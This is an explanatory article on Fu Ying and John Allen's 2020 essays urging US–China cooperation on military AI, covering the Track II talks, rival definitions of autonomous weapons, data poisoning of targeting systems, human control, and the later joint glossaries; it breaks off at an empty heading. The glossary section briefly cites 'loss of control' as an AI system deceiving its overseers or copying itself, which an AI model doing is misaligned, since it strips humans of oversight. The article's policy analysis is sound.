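# Fu Ying and John Allen's case for US–China cooperation on military AI risk

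## Why American and Chinese experts began talks on military AI in 2019

*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* is a pair of short essays by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, and John Allen, a retired four-star US Marine Corps general. The Berggruen Institute's magazine, Noema, published them on 17 December 2020. Fu and Allen had spent the previous 15 months leading unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on military uses of artificial intelligence. They argued that the two countries should agree on limits for AI weapons while few were in service, because armed forces are reluctant to give up a capability once they have paid for it and planned around it.

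Fu had been ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom before becoming vice minister, and later chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. She then became the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Allen had commanded the NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, and by the time of the talks was president of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Both had the standing to get a report read at home, which was important for the kind of talks they planned.

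### The vocabulary

An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon, or a system supporting its use, that relies on AI for tasks such as finding, identifying or selecting targets. A hypothetical example is an armed drone that a navy sends over a disputed strait, with onboard software that recognises ships in the camera picture and selects which ones to attack. A program on shore that only ranks targets for a commander would also count.

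Under the law of war, any strike must satisfy two rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, such as a missile boat from the fishing boat next to it. Proportionality requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the military advantage, so a crowded ferry at the same pier may rule out an otherwise lawful attack. "Proportionality" has a different meaning in the law of self-defence, where the force a state uses must fit the attack it is answering, so the loss of one patrol boat does not justify striking every airfield along the coast.

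Human control is the requirement that people, not machines, make or can overrule decisions to use force. How much involvement this takes is disputed. A drone operator might approve every shot (a human "in the loop") or only watch, with the power to call the drone off ("on the loop"). Neither arrangement helps much if the operator trusts information that an enemy has corrupted. In data poisoning, for example, the enemy tampers with the data the software learns from, so that it mistakes fishing boats for missile boats.

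If a ship's automatic defences shoot the drone down and a second drone returns fire before either captain has consulted superiors, the conflict has escalated even though nobody chose to enlarge it. Escalation can be deliberate or unintended. Drones can also do harm without firing. If a navy buys them to watch its own coast, its neighbour may think it is preparing an attack and buy drones in response, leaving neither safer, a situation called a security dilemma. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes such conduct easier to interpret without limiting anyone's weapons, such as announcing drone patrols in advance or keeping a hotline open.

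### Why unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks Track I, and talks between experts and former officials Track II. If a serving official suggests a limit on drone patrols, the other side will treat it as something close to an offer. A retired general can suggest the same limit, see how the other side reacts and take the idea home, and the government can disown it if the reaction is bad. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper for Brookings, recommended unofficial talks with potential adversaries, arguing that they allow a more open conversation and can produce options that existing channels would not.

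According to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by the CISS researchers Xiao and Zhu (2024), the two institutions did keep their governments informed, inviting official observers and sending summary reports to government departments. Track II talks give experts freedom, but the agreements they reach bind nobody. In 2020, Allen described the shared conclusions as those of the experts and not necessarily of their governments.

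Allen later wrote that in 2019 there was a "marked absence" of sustained dialogue between the American and Chinese governments on AI and national security. Relations were also deteriorating more generally. In November 2019 Henry Kissinger, who as national security adviser had prepared the American opening to China in the early 1970s, warned that the two countries were "in the foothills" of a cold war, as Chandler and Elegant (2019) reported in *Kissinger's Warning*.

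Meanwhile, both militaries were investing in AI. China's national AI plan of July 2017 called for the use of AI in command decisions and defence equipment. That autumn, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to speed up "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. In a defence white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap. Kania, who collected these statements, however, found no direct evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon".

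She also thought that American announcements, such as the Third Offset Strategy, may have spurred the Chinese effort. The strategy was a Pentagon initiative of the mid-2010s to keep a military lead through new technology. If she was right, the security dilemma was operating before either side had much to deploy, and each was reacting largely to the other's plans.

### Two ways of defining the problem

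The United States had a written policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a human is supervising and can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. This category includes many "fire and forget" missiles.

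In practice, the approval a weapon needed depended on its type. Three kinds of system went through normal procurement: semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, as long as they did not select people as targets; and autonomous systems for non-lethal tasks, such as some electronic attacks on equipment. For anything else, two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve the system before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive most of the review's requirements in an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

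The directive's central requirement was that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (unrelated to CISS), explains that this does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often think it does. Even an American colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements made this mistake in public in 2021. The Department of Defense kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023.

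The directive's drafters worried about "unintended engagement", meaning force that harms people or damages objects the operators never meant to attack. Their remedies were testing, training, clear interfaces and protection against hacking. American diplomats presented much the same view at the United Nations in Geneva, where governments were discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper that shares the directive's title, called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework". The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed identifying characteristics of such weapons instead of negotiating a definition. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment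 and Use of Emerging Technologies*, from August 2018, described the key issue as ensuring that machines do what commanders and operators intend.

China defined the problem as a particular sort of machine. In a position paper for the April 2018 meeting in Geneva, its delegation listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, which Kania (2018) examined in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*:

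- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

On 13 April, the last day of the meeting, the delegation announced that China wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that when campaigners asked about the scope, the delegation said China supported a ban on use but not on development or production. The United States, Russia, France, Israel and the United Kingdom refused to negotiate any new law. Kania noted that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms the day China made its announcement.

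The American and Chinese definitions can classify the same weapon differently. One example is a drone that flies over enemy territory and finds and destroys radars on its own, but that a distant operator can call back. The American directive counts it as an autonomous weapon and requires the senior review because the drone is not defending a ship or base. It is not an autonomous weapon under China's five points, because someone can stop it. The PLA's dictionary was much closer to the American usage. Its 2011 edition defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which would include the drone.

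Kania suspected that this was deliberate. She thought China could side with the countries that wanted a ban, put pressure on democracies with more sensitive publics, and keep building nearly everything it wanted. That is plausible, but she also gave two reasons to doubt the worst version of it. China had accepted real constraints in some earlier arms control treaties, and a military that prizes central control is unlikely to want weapons it cannot direct. The United States did little to restrain itself either. It set internal hurdles that its own officials could lower, and it refused international ones.

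The two countries' different definitions were an obstacle to negotiation. An agreement to ban "fully autonomous weapons" would have covered many systems under the US definition and almost none under China's. China also had no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so American experts had no public Chinese rules to compare with their own. Resolving these problems takes time and candour, and a formal UN meeting of 84 countries allows little of either.

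### Allen and "hyperwar"

Allen had been writing about the speed of AI-driven combat for two years before the talks, but at first he drew a different lesson from it. In "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, he and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain described a future kind of war in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The article contains two fictional battles. In one, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples an American destroyer within minutes because the crew cannot react in time. In the other, set in 2027, a destroyer with its own autonomous defences survives a similar attack, and the captain reflects that almost every step that waited for a human had put the ship at risk.

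The article calls for attention to the moral side of hyperwar, but its main recommendation is that the United States invest so that it is ready to wage hyperwar and is not surprised by it. Husain ran the AI company SparkCognition and Allen sat on its board, which is relevant to their case for more spending on AI.

The pair expressed more worry in a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute in August 2018. They suggested that leaders may find wars easier to justify when they lose machines instead of soldiers, and asked whether this would lead to more conflict and "escalatory reprisals". They left the question open and again recommended investment. The concern with speed in Allen's 2020 essay therefore goes back to 2017, and the concern with escalation to 2018 at the latest. The pair did not discuss agreed restraint with China in either article.

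The hyperwar articles also provide grounds for a strong objection to what Allen later proposed. If waiting for a human can mean losing the ship, a navy that promises to wait puts itself at a disadvantage. It has little reason to do so unless its rival makes the same promise and it can check whether the rival is keeping it. This can be read as an argument either against restraint or for talking to the rival.

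### How the project began

In 2018 CISS began studying how AI affects national security and international relations, and whether countries could agree on common norms. In July 2019 Fu moderated a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, where the CISS project team presented a survey of young Chinese people's views on AI risks. That year CISS and Brookings launched a joint project on AI and international security, which Xiao and Zhu say Fu and Allen initiated. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, helped organise the talks, and Berggruen published the essays that came out of them.

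The first of three one-day rounds took place in Beijing in October 2019. The timing was awkward. That month China's delegation at the UN General Assembly called for a binding agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in November the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, complained that Chinese firms were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as capable of full autonomy.

A better-known conversation followed on 21 November 2019, at the New Economy Forum in Beijing, where Fu discussed AI with Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to Fu, Kissinger had asked to take part. The first round of talks was already over, so this exchange cannot have started the project, but it does show how Fu was thinking at the time. In her published remarks, *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019), she described superintelligent AI as still far off,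 but said that fear of AI was growing along with the hopes for it. More than five years later, in *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025), she recalled telling the two Americans that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with everyone else, but that the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other.

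Fu and Allen led their teams at the second round in Munich on 14 February 2020, with some of the Chinese scholars joining by video (CISS, *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich*, 2020). The two sides had already exchanged their findings from the first phase. The next day Fu and Schmidt, who by then chaired a US national commission on AI, spoke at a public session of the Munich Security Conference, and Allen commented on their discussion. That session dealt mainly with jobs, privacy and values, while the talks on weapons stayed private.

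Covid travel restrictions forced the third round online in October 2020. The participants had agreed to keep the discussions and findings confidential, and did so until the essays appeared that December.

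## What Fu Ying and John Allen argued in December 2020

Fu and Allen wrote separate essays with a short joint introduction. Fu describes the dangers of AI weapons and what the Chinese experts wanted done about them. Allen reports what the two teams discussed and agreed on, and argues for acting soon.

### Fu Ying's essay

Fu begins with the proposal to ban weapons that can identify and kill people on their own. She objects on practical grounds, arguing that countries would struggle to agree on a ban, that any talks would drag on, and that at the current pace of AI development "militarization is all but inevitable". She would rather hold AI-enabled weapons to existing international law and have countries work together to prevent accidents and misuse.

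Fu Ying was right to doubt that the talks would soon produce a major global convention. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, still considers one unlikely in the short term, according to Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'*. Fu Ying's alternative, holding such weapons to existing law, is weaker. Governments are still debating whether that law is enough to govern them, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains. If it isn't, applying it will not settle much.

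The first of three dangers Fu names is that strikes may go beyond their target. She writes that AI has "inherent technical defects" that may make it hard for an attacker to limit a strike, which could harm civilians and escalate the conflict. She doubts that current systems can reliably tell military from civilian targets while also limiting indirect damage.

Her next concern is data. Machine learning needs a lot of it, and nobody can yet keep all bias out of the data or the algorithms, so a system may give commanders bad advice. An enemy can also cause this on purpose. In Fu's example, another country contaminates the training data, the system produces false reconnaissance, and commanders move their forces in response to something that isn't there. This is dangerous even if nobody fires a weapon, because the troop movement alone could alarm a rival.

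Fu calls the difficulty of getting people and machines to work together the "ultimate challenge". She argues that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), deep learning (finding patterns in data using layered networks) and expert systems (following rules that people wrote) cannot accurately reflect human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values. The systems are also hard to interpret and lack common sense, which in her view could worsen a battlefield clash or even escalate an international crisis.

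Her most detailed remedies are rules for every stage of handling data, from collection and labelling to use and monitoring. She wants armed forces to gather training data lawfully, check that the labels are accurate and watch for contamination. She also wants a minimum size for datasets but gives no figure. A minimum size is questionable, since a large dataset can still be out of date or poisoned. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a CISS report on military AI and US–China cooperation, also cites research suggesting that some important military uses generate little data and that advanced algorithms can work well with small amounts.

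Fu also says countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". She says no current AI has a sense of responsibility, so taken literally, the rule would seem to cover every decision aid that either military was building. She presumably meant something narrower, but she doesn't say what.

The Chinese experts also wanted a threshold for human involvement, because AI weapons "can hardly tell what attacks are necessary, appropriate and balanced". To help set one, they proposed grading weapons by autonomy. Fu gives five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Countries could then decide what a human must do at each level. She does not define the levels or say which should be banned.

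Even in this rough form, the scale might have helped with the two countries' conflicting definitions. China's 2018 definition at the UN covered only machines that nobody could stop, which would belong at the top of the scale. A drone that hunts radars by itself but that an operator can recall would rank lower, and the two sides could at least have discussed what control it needed.

However, a grade describes the machine and gives little information about the person supervising it. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese delegation, raised this problem in a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a later paper from the same series of talks. He wrote that in many systems nominally under human control, the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene. Sun would also base the required level of human control on how a system is used, with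 strict control for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, and looser control for some logistics and surveillance.

### John Allen's essay

Allen starts with the security dilemma, which he says had been latent between the two countries and was growing more intense. Each was watching the other's AI weapons programmes and trying to work out what they meant, with little direct communication. For this reason, both teams agreed at the outset that the main value of the talks would be in learning how the other side makes decisions about such weapons. They would look for common norms if they could. The talks covered four topics:

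- **Off-limits targets.** Do AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, or "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them?
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can these help countries avoid escalation that neither side intended?
- **Off-limits data.** Should there be limits on the data used to train weapons, or an agreement not to corrupt each other's training data?
- **Norm-building.** What part, if any, should the two countries play in developing international rules?

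Machine-learning systems often fail in ways that people do not expect or understand, so both teams of experts wanted more testing and more research on "explainable AI", meaning systems whose outputs people can trace to reasons. Both also worried that fast systems could escalate a conflict rapidly, that the weapons would spread to non-state groups, and that civilians would die because a system made a mistake or someone had tampered with it.

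Allen then lists three points that both teams affirmed. First, AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality, and their developers and operators should be trained and held accountable for compliance. Second, the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Third, the two sides should keep talking.

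These are modest commitments. The Pentagon's own directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets each military decide how much is enough. The Chinese account of the October round (CISS, 2020) is stronger, reporting agreement that people should supervise an AI system's autonomous decisions from start to finish. A captain who switched on a ship's automatic defences and then left the room might satisfy Allen's wording, depending on what counts as appropriate, but would not satisfy CISS's. The most demanding item on Allen's list may be holding developers responsible as well as operators, because that would affect how companies design and test a weapon long before anyone uses it.

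### How bad data could cause a crisis

A made-up example helps show why Fu and Allen both cared so much about data. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. A targeting system detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. An enemy then poisons the system's training data, and the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags rises to 5%.

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
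|---|---:|---:|
| Military vehicles flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 198 | 495 |
| Civilian share of all targets | about 68% | about 84% |

Even before the poisoning, about two thirds of the targets are civilian. The system correctly identifies 98% of civilian vehicles, but there are 99 of them for every military one, so the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the military vehicles it detects. Most of the targets would be military only if the false-flag rate fell below about 1%.

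Human oversight could help a lot. If reviewers caught nine out of ten false flags, only about 20 civilian vehicles would remain on the original list. But reviewers need information that doesn't come from the same faulty source. They also need time, and the poisoned system flags 590 vehicles for them to check instead of 293.

Errors in the underlying data can lead to attacks on civilians. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 165 people, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The building had once been part of a naval base, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as military about a decade after it became a separate civilian site. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the label could have expected little civilian harm, so the strike might have appeared to pass both the distinction and proportionality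 tests.

Early accounts disagreed about AI's role. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called the question unclear. In September, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relayed American reports that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and poor intelligence. Some staff had expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, to flag outdated information. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. An American analyst had noticed the change of use in 2019, but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military database. The case combines Fu's concern about data with her concern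 about how people work with machines, although nobody had poisoned the data.

If the vehicles in the example belonged to a rival state, its leaders would see hundreds of wrecked civilian lorries, many perhaps of the same model, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. They could easily conclude that the attack was deliberate. The attacker may say that its system failed, but a government that had meant to hit the lorries could say the same. To prove its innocence, the attacker might have to show its rival how the system works. If a third party had poisoned the data, the attacker might not know what had gone wrong.

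A similar incident has already occurred between China and the United States without AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, gave the Chinese government the official American explanation, which was that the intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office. An intelligence officer had the office's street address and mistakenly picked the embassy after estimating the office's position from the house numbers on parallel streets, a method that Pickering called totally inappropriate for precision targeting.

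The checks failed because American databases still listed the embassy at its old address on the other side of the city, although the correct address was in the phone book. The no-strike list contained the same error as the target database, so comparing the two did not reveal it. One officer suspected it was the wrong building, but after missed calls and poor follow-up, his doubts never reached senior commanders.

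ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' oral histories, records that President Clinton apologised but many in China still believed the bombing was deliberate. Pickering delivered his explanation almost six weeks after the attack. Two militaries using fast automated weapons might have only minutes to sort out a similar mistake. Zhu describes a war game by RAND, an American research organisation, in which China and the United States had both deployed many unmanned systems in East Asia. The players lost control of the crisis, and it ended in a local war.

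### Where the essays differ and what they leave out

Fu and Allen both discuss proportionality, but not always in the same sense. Fu describes the self-defence rule without using the word "proportionality". Allen appears to mean the law-of-war rule on civilian harm when he pairs proportionality with distinction, but his list of topics also presents it as a way to avoid escalation, which is closer to Fu's meaning. According to CISS (2020), Li Bin, the leader of the Chinese team, said at a Tsinghua forum the day after the essays came out that developers and operators needed training in both kinds of proportionality.

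The difference affects what software could do. An AI system might be able to estimate from camera images how many civilians are near a target. It couldn't determine from those images how serious the original attack was or what response would be justified, which are largely political judgements.

Fu and Allen also present themselves differently. Fu writes that "China is ready to work with the U.S." and promotes Xi Jinping's proposal for a G20 meeting on AI, Foreign Minister Wang Yi's data security initiative and a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards. As she describes them, none of these is about weapons, and she says nothing about China's own military programmes. Allen is more careful to separate the experts from their governments. He neither promotes American policy nor examines American weapons programmes.

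Both essays leave some of the hardest questions unanswered. Allen puts off-limits targets first on his list, but neither he nor Fu names one. At the Tsinghua forum, Chinese experts suggested a "traffic light" rule that would allow AI weapons to attack only "fully identified" military targets. This largely repeats the rule of distinction, although it could be stricter than American practice, which according to Just Security accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military.

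Neither author explains how one country could check that the other was keeping a promise. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, explained in his response to Sisson why this is so difficult. Civilian and military networks may use the same AI software, and an outsider can hardly tell which military drones or satellites have AI on board. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets. Kania had similarly found it difficult to judge from outside how sophisticated China's supposedly autonomous weapons were.

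The essays also contain no rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Allen mentions nuclear stockpiles only as a warning from the Cold War. The omission is surprising because the head of the Pentagon's AI centre had said publicly in September 2019 that humans would keep control of launch decisions. By the end of 2021, according to Zhu, scholars' proposals for controlling AI weapons generally included a ban on nuclear uses.

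### Is it easier to agree early?

Allen argues for acting early mainly because militaries that accepted limits then would give up little they already had. Most AI-enabled weapons in 2020 were immature and not yet in wide use. Once a military had paid for the weapons and built its plans and doctrine around them, it would be less willing to accept limits. Meanwhile, the security dilemma would push each side to speed up its work to offset the other's progress. Allen compares this with cybersecurity, where serious debate began only after the world had built its networks and attackers had started to exploit them.

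At the Tsinghua forum, Fu made the same point about nuclear weapons and said that consensus on governing them had come too late. But the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limits, after building enormous arsenals. The nuclear case suggests that late agreement is possible, though the world may have to live through a very dangerous period first.

A more serious objection is that immature technology may be easy to give up, but it is also hard to define. Negotiators in 2020 could not know which uses of AI would matter most, so a ban might have covered harmless systems and missed dangerous ones. A software update could also change a drone's level of autonomy without any visible sign. Governments may also be reluctant to give up a weapon before they know what it can do.

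Later evidence supports this objection. Zhu, Qiao and Su's (2023) study of the UN debate on human control, *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, found that states still disagreed on how to define lethal autonomous weapons and how much control humans needed to have. The American and Chinese teams also had trouble with vocabulary and decided they needed parallel glossaries. The first version of Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) appeared almost five years after the teams' first meeting.

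The best reply is that countries can regulate what their forces do without first agreeing on what an AI weapon is. Kahl suggests a pledge that a human must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as the interception of an aircraft. This would apply to every weapon, so nobody would have to decide which were autonomous. He also proposes a standard procedure for contacting the other side when an AI-enabled system does something unintended, which the attacker in the vehicle example would need. Chang, in *Taming the Terminator*, similarly argues for targeted measures and gradual progress, because comprehensive regulation faces large geopolitical obstacles.

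Kahl's pledge would still depend on trust, since an outsider could not easily confirm that a human had given the order. The reply also weakens part of Allen's case, because rivals can agree on procedures after they have deployed a weapon. They may therefore have much longer to agree on this kind of rule than he feared. Starting early would still help, because armed forces could build the procedures into their training as the weapons arrived and have them in place before the first serious accident.

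## The essay's reception and the later unofficial talks, 2020–2026

The first published responses to the essays were friendly, and one came from inside the project. In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, a companion piece in Noema, Nathan Gardels argued that conflict with China was inevitable but that the two countries still had to cooperate on some dangers, as "a partnership of rivals". He hoped for a code of conduct on military AI. Gardels edited Noema and had co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped pay for the talks, so his praise is weak evidence of how outsiders received the essays.

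His article is better evidence of how loosely the teams had worded their agreement. Gardels wrote of keeping human commanders "always in the loop", while Allen had reported agreement only on "appropriate" oversight or control. Gardels took proportionality to mean a proportionate response to an attack, which is the rule for self-defence. He worried most about AI in nuclear command, for which neither essay had proposed a rule.

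Zheng's *China-US relations*, in the South China Morning Post, reported Fu's speech at the Tsinghua forum alongside Allen's remark that countries "need not revert to the kind of brinkmanship" of the Cold War. Fu told the forum that she wanted "a very inclusive international governance committee" to write norms for AI. This is hard to reconcile with her essay, because a large committee would probably face the slow negotiations she had predicted for a ban. The Americans preferred to start with fewer countries. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks at Brookings, said in a public webinar (transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025) that nuclear norms had begun between two rivals and then spread to other countries, and he hoped AI norms would do the same.

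Much of the later discussion has been about the talks behind the essays, and not about the essays themselves.

### Fourteen rounds of talks

The two teams have held about two rounds of talks a year since October 2019. They had held nine by February 2024, 11 by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up this pace even when relations were at their worst, and met in third countries when they met in person. Xiao and Zhu also describe the progress as halting. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said at the webinar that new sanctions could make the talks harder.

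Allen left Brookings in 2022. By January 2025 Colin Kahl, the former under secretary of defense, led the American team, and he said he had held the role for "the past couple of years". On the Chinese side, CISS's interim report on the talks (2024) lists scholars of law, computing and international relations, and two retired senior colonels who had worked at the PLA's National Defense University. It also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

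Fu continued to make her case in public. In 2025 she returned to her 2019 argument that cooperation could keep AI under human control, a broader claim than the one in her 2020 essay. The case for limits on weapons does not depend on her fear that AI could escape human control, because a targeting system nowhere near intelligent enough to do so can still start a crisis by mistaking a lorry for a tank.

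In the early rounds each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. Suppose each military knows that its own targeting software is unreliable but believes its rival hasn't recognised the same problem in its software. Each will then expect the other to deploy early, and will be tempted to cut its own testing to keep up. A memo showing that the rival understands the problem reduces that pressure but can't remove it entirely, since a military may understand a risk and still decide to take it.

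The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, started with simple scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, and later ones covered disinformation and the use of nuclear weapons. Xiao and Zhu add autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

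The two sides took turns proposing scenarios. According to Schneider, their different choices showed what each side feared most. The games also revealed misperceptions and real disagreements. But players in a seminar have no ships to lose and no superiors to answer to, so the games are better at uncovering misunderstandings than at predicting what either government would do.

By early 2024 the teams had filled the largest gap in the 2020 essays. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes further than the points the teams had affirmed in 2020 because it names a particular decision that a machine may not make. But it covers only that last step, so a president who personally orders a launch because a faulty AI system has reported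 incoming missiles would still comply with it.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams set up a working group on terminology at their seventh round, and it first met in August 2023. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, with 25 in common. The group was still planning a joint glossary in September, according to CISS (2023). Xiao Qian said the teams took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

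The teams produced two glossaries. The Americans published theirs on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. The Chinese published a first set in 2024 and two further parts on AI risks in 2025. Xiao and Zhu speak of "consensus on 25 terms", but each side wrote its own definitions, so they seem to have agreed mainly on which terms needed defining. Brookings says that the teams deliberately compared definitions instead of looking for a lowest common denominator.

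Their entries on "meaningful human control" show why this was worth doing. The definition from Brookings (2024), which comes from a paper by the American scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, has three parts:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that control is effective.

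CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that this is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. The Chinese experts understand it to mean that humans must confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, and that the weapon must not rely only on its sensors or software.

The two definitions could give different results for the drone that hunts radars by itself but that an operator can recall. The American definition is about what the operator knows, so it could be met if the operator has studied the area, knows the drone's limits and decides to launch it, even though nobody approves each strike. The Chinese definition, which is about when the operator steps in, would not be met because no human confirms the target before the drone attacks.

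An operator might approve hundreds of targets, spending a few seconds on each and relying only on the software's label. This would satisfy a literal reading of the Chinese definition, because a human confirmed every strike, but not the American one, because the operator lacked the information to make an informed decision. Sun Chenghao's complaint about humans who give only formal approval therefore applies to his own side's definition. A good agreement would probably need to require both a point at which a person must decide and enough independent information for them to decide well.

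Neither definition is government policy. The Pentagon's directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. The Chinese glossary also quotes China's 2022 working paper to the UN, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have the five characteristics China listed in 2018. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it stays under human control and people can intervene at any time. The radar-hunting drone might well count as acceptable, so the Chinese experts appear to have set a stricter test than their government.

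The term "loss of control" causes a similar problem. To the Americans, it means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI and started from its ordinary meaning, which also covers a machine that fails to work according to its rules or its users' wishes. If Beijing told Washington that it had "lost control" of a drone, it might mean that the rudder was broken, while American officers might imagine a much more serious failure of the drone's AI.

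Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, argued at the webinar that understanding why the two sides define a term differently is valuable in itself. It helps prevent misunderstandings, but is less useful to anyone drafting an agreement, who eventually has to choose a wording. In May 2026, Jiang wrote in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that working out what meaningful human control looks like in practice would still take more research on real military systems.

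### A separate channel in Thailand

In May 2024, around the time of the first official US–China talks on AI, a group of American and Chinese experts separate from the Brookings–CISS dialogue met in Thailand for unofficial talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews about the meeting with Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and a former senior American official who stayed anonymous.

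Shanahan said the two sides in this group had also misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. They then worked on a voluntary code of conduct and on standards for testing AI, which the Americans hoped to finish in Thailand.

In one of the group's exercises, a weapon from one country killed a pilot from another because of a fault in its algorithm. The country responsible wanted to show that this was an accident. The participants quickly concluded that in a tense relationship nobody would believe it unless the country had already done extensive work on safety standards and openness. The Americans therefore wanted rules for investigating accidents, which would require a country to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. Neither side was likely to let the other run the investigation, so the rules would have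 to make a country's inquiry into its own weapon credible.

The discussions could be rough. The anonymous official recalled that when the group talked about acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75% and asked whether the toll was "one dead American". He may have been joking. Either way, the disagreement came out only because the group was discussing numbers, and a general commitment to safe weapons would have hidden it.

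### From ranking risks to drawing red lines

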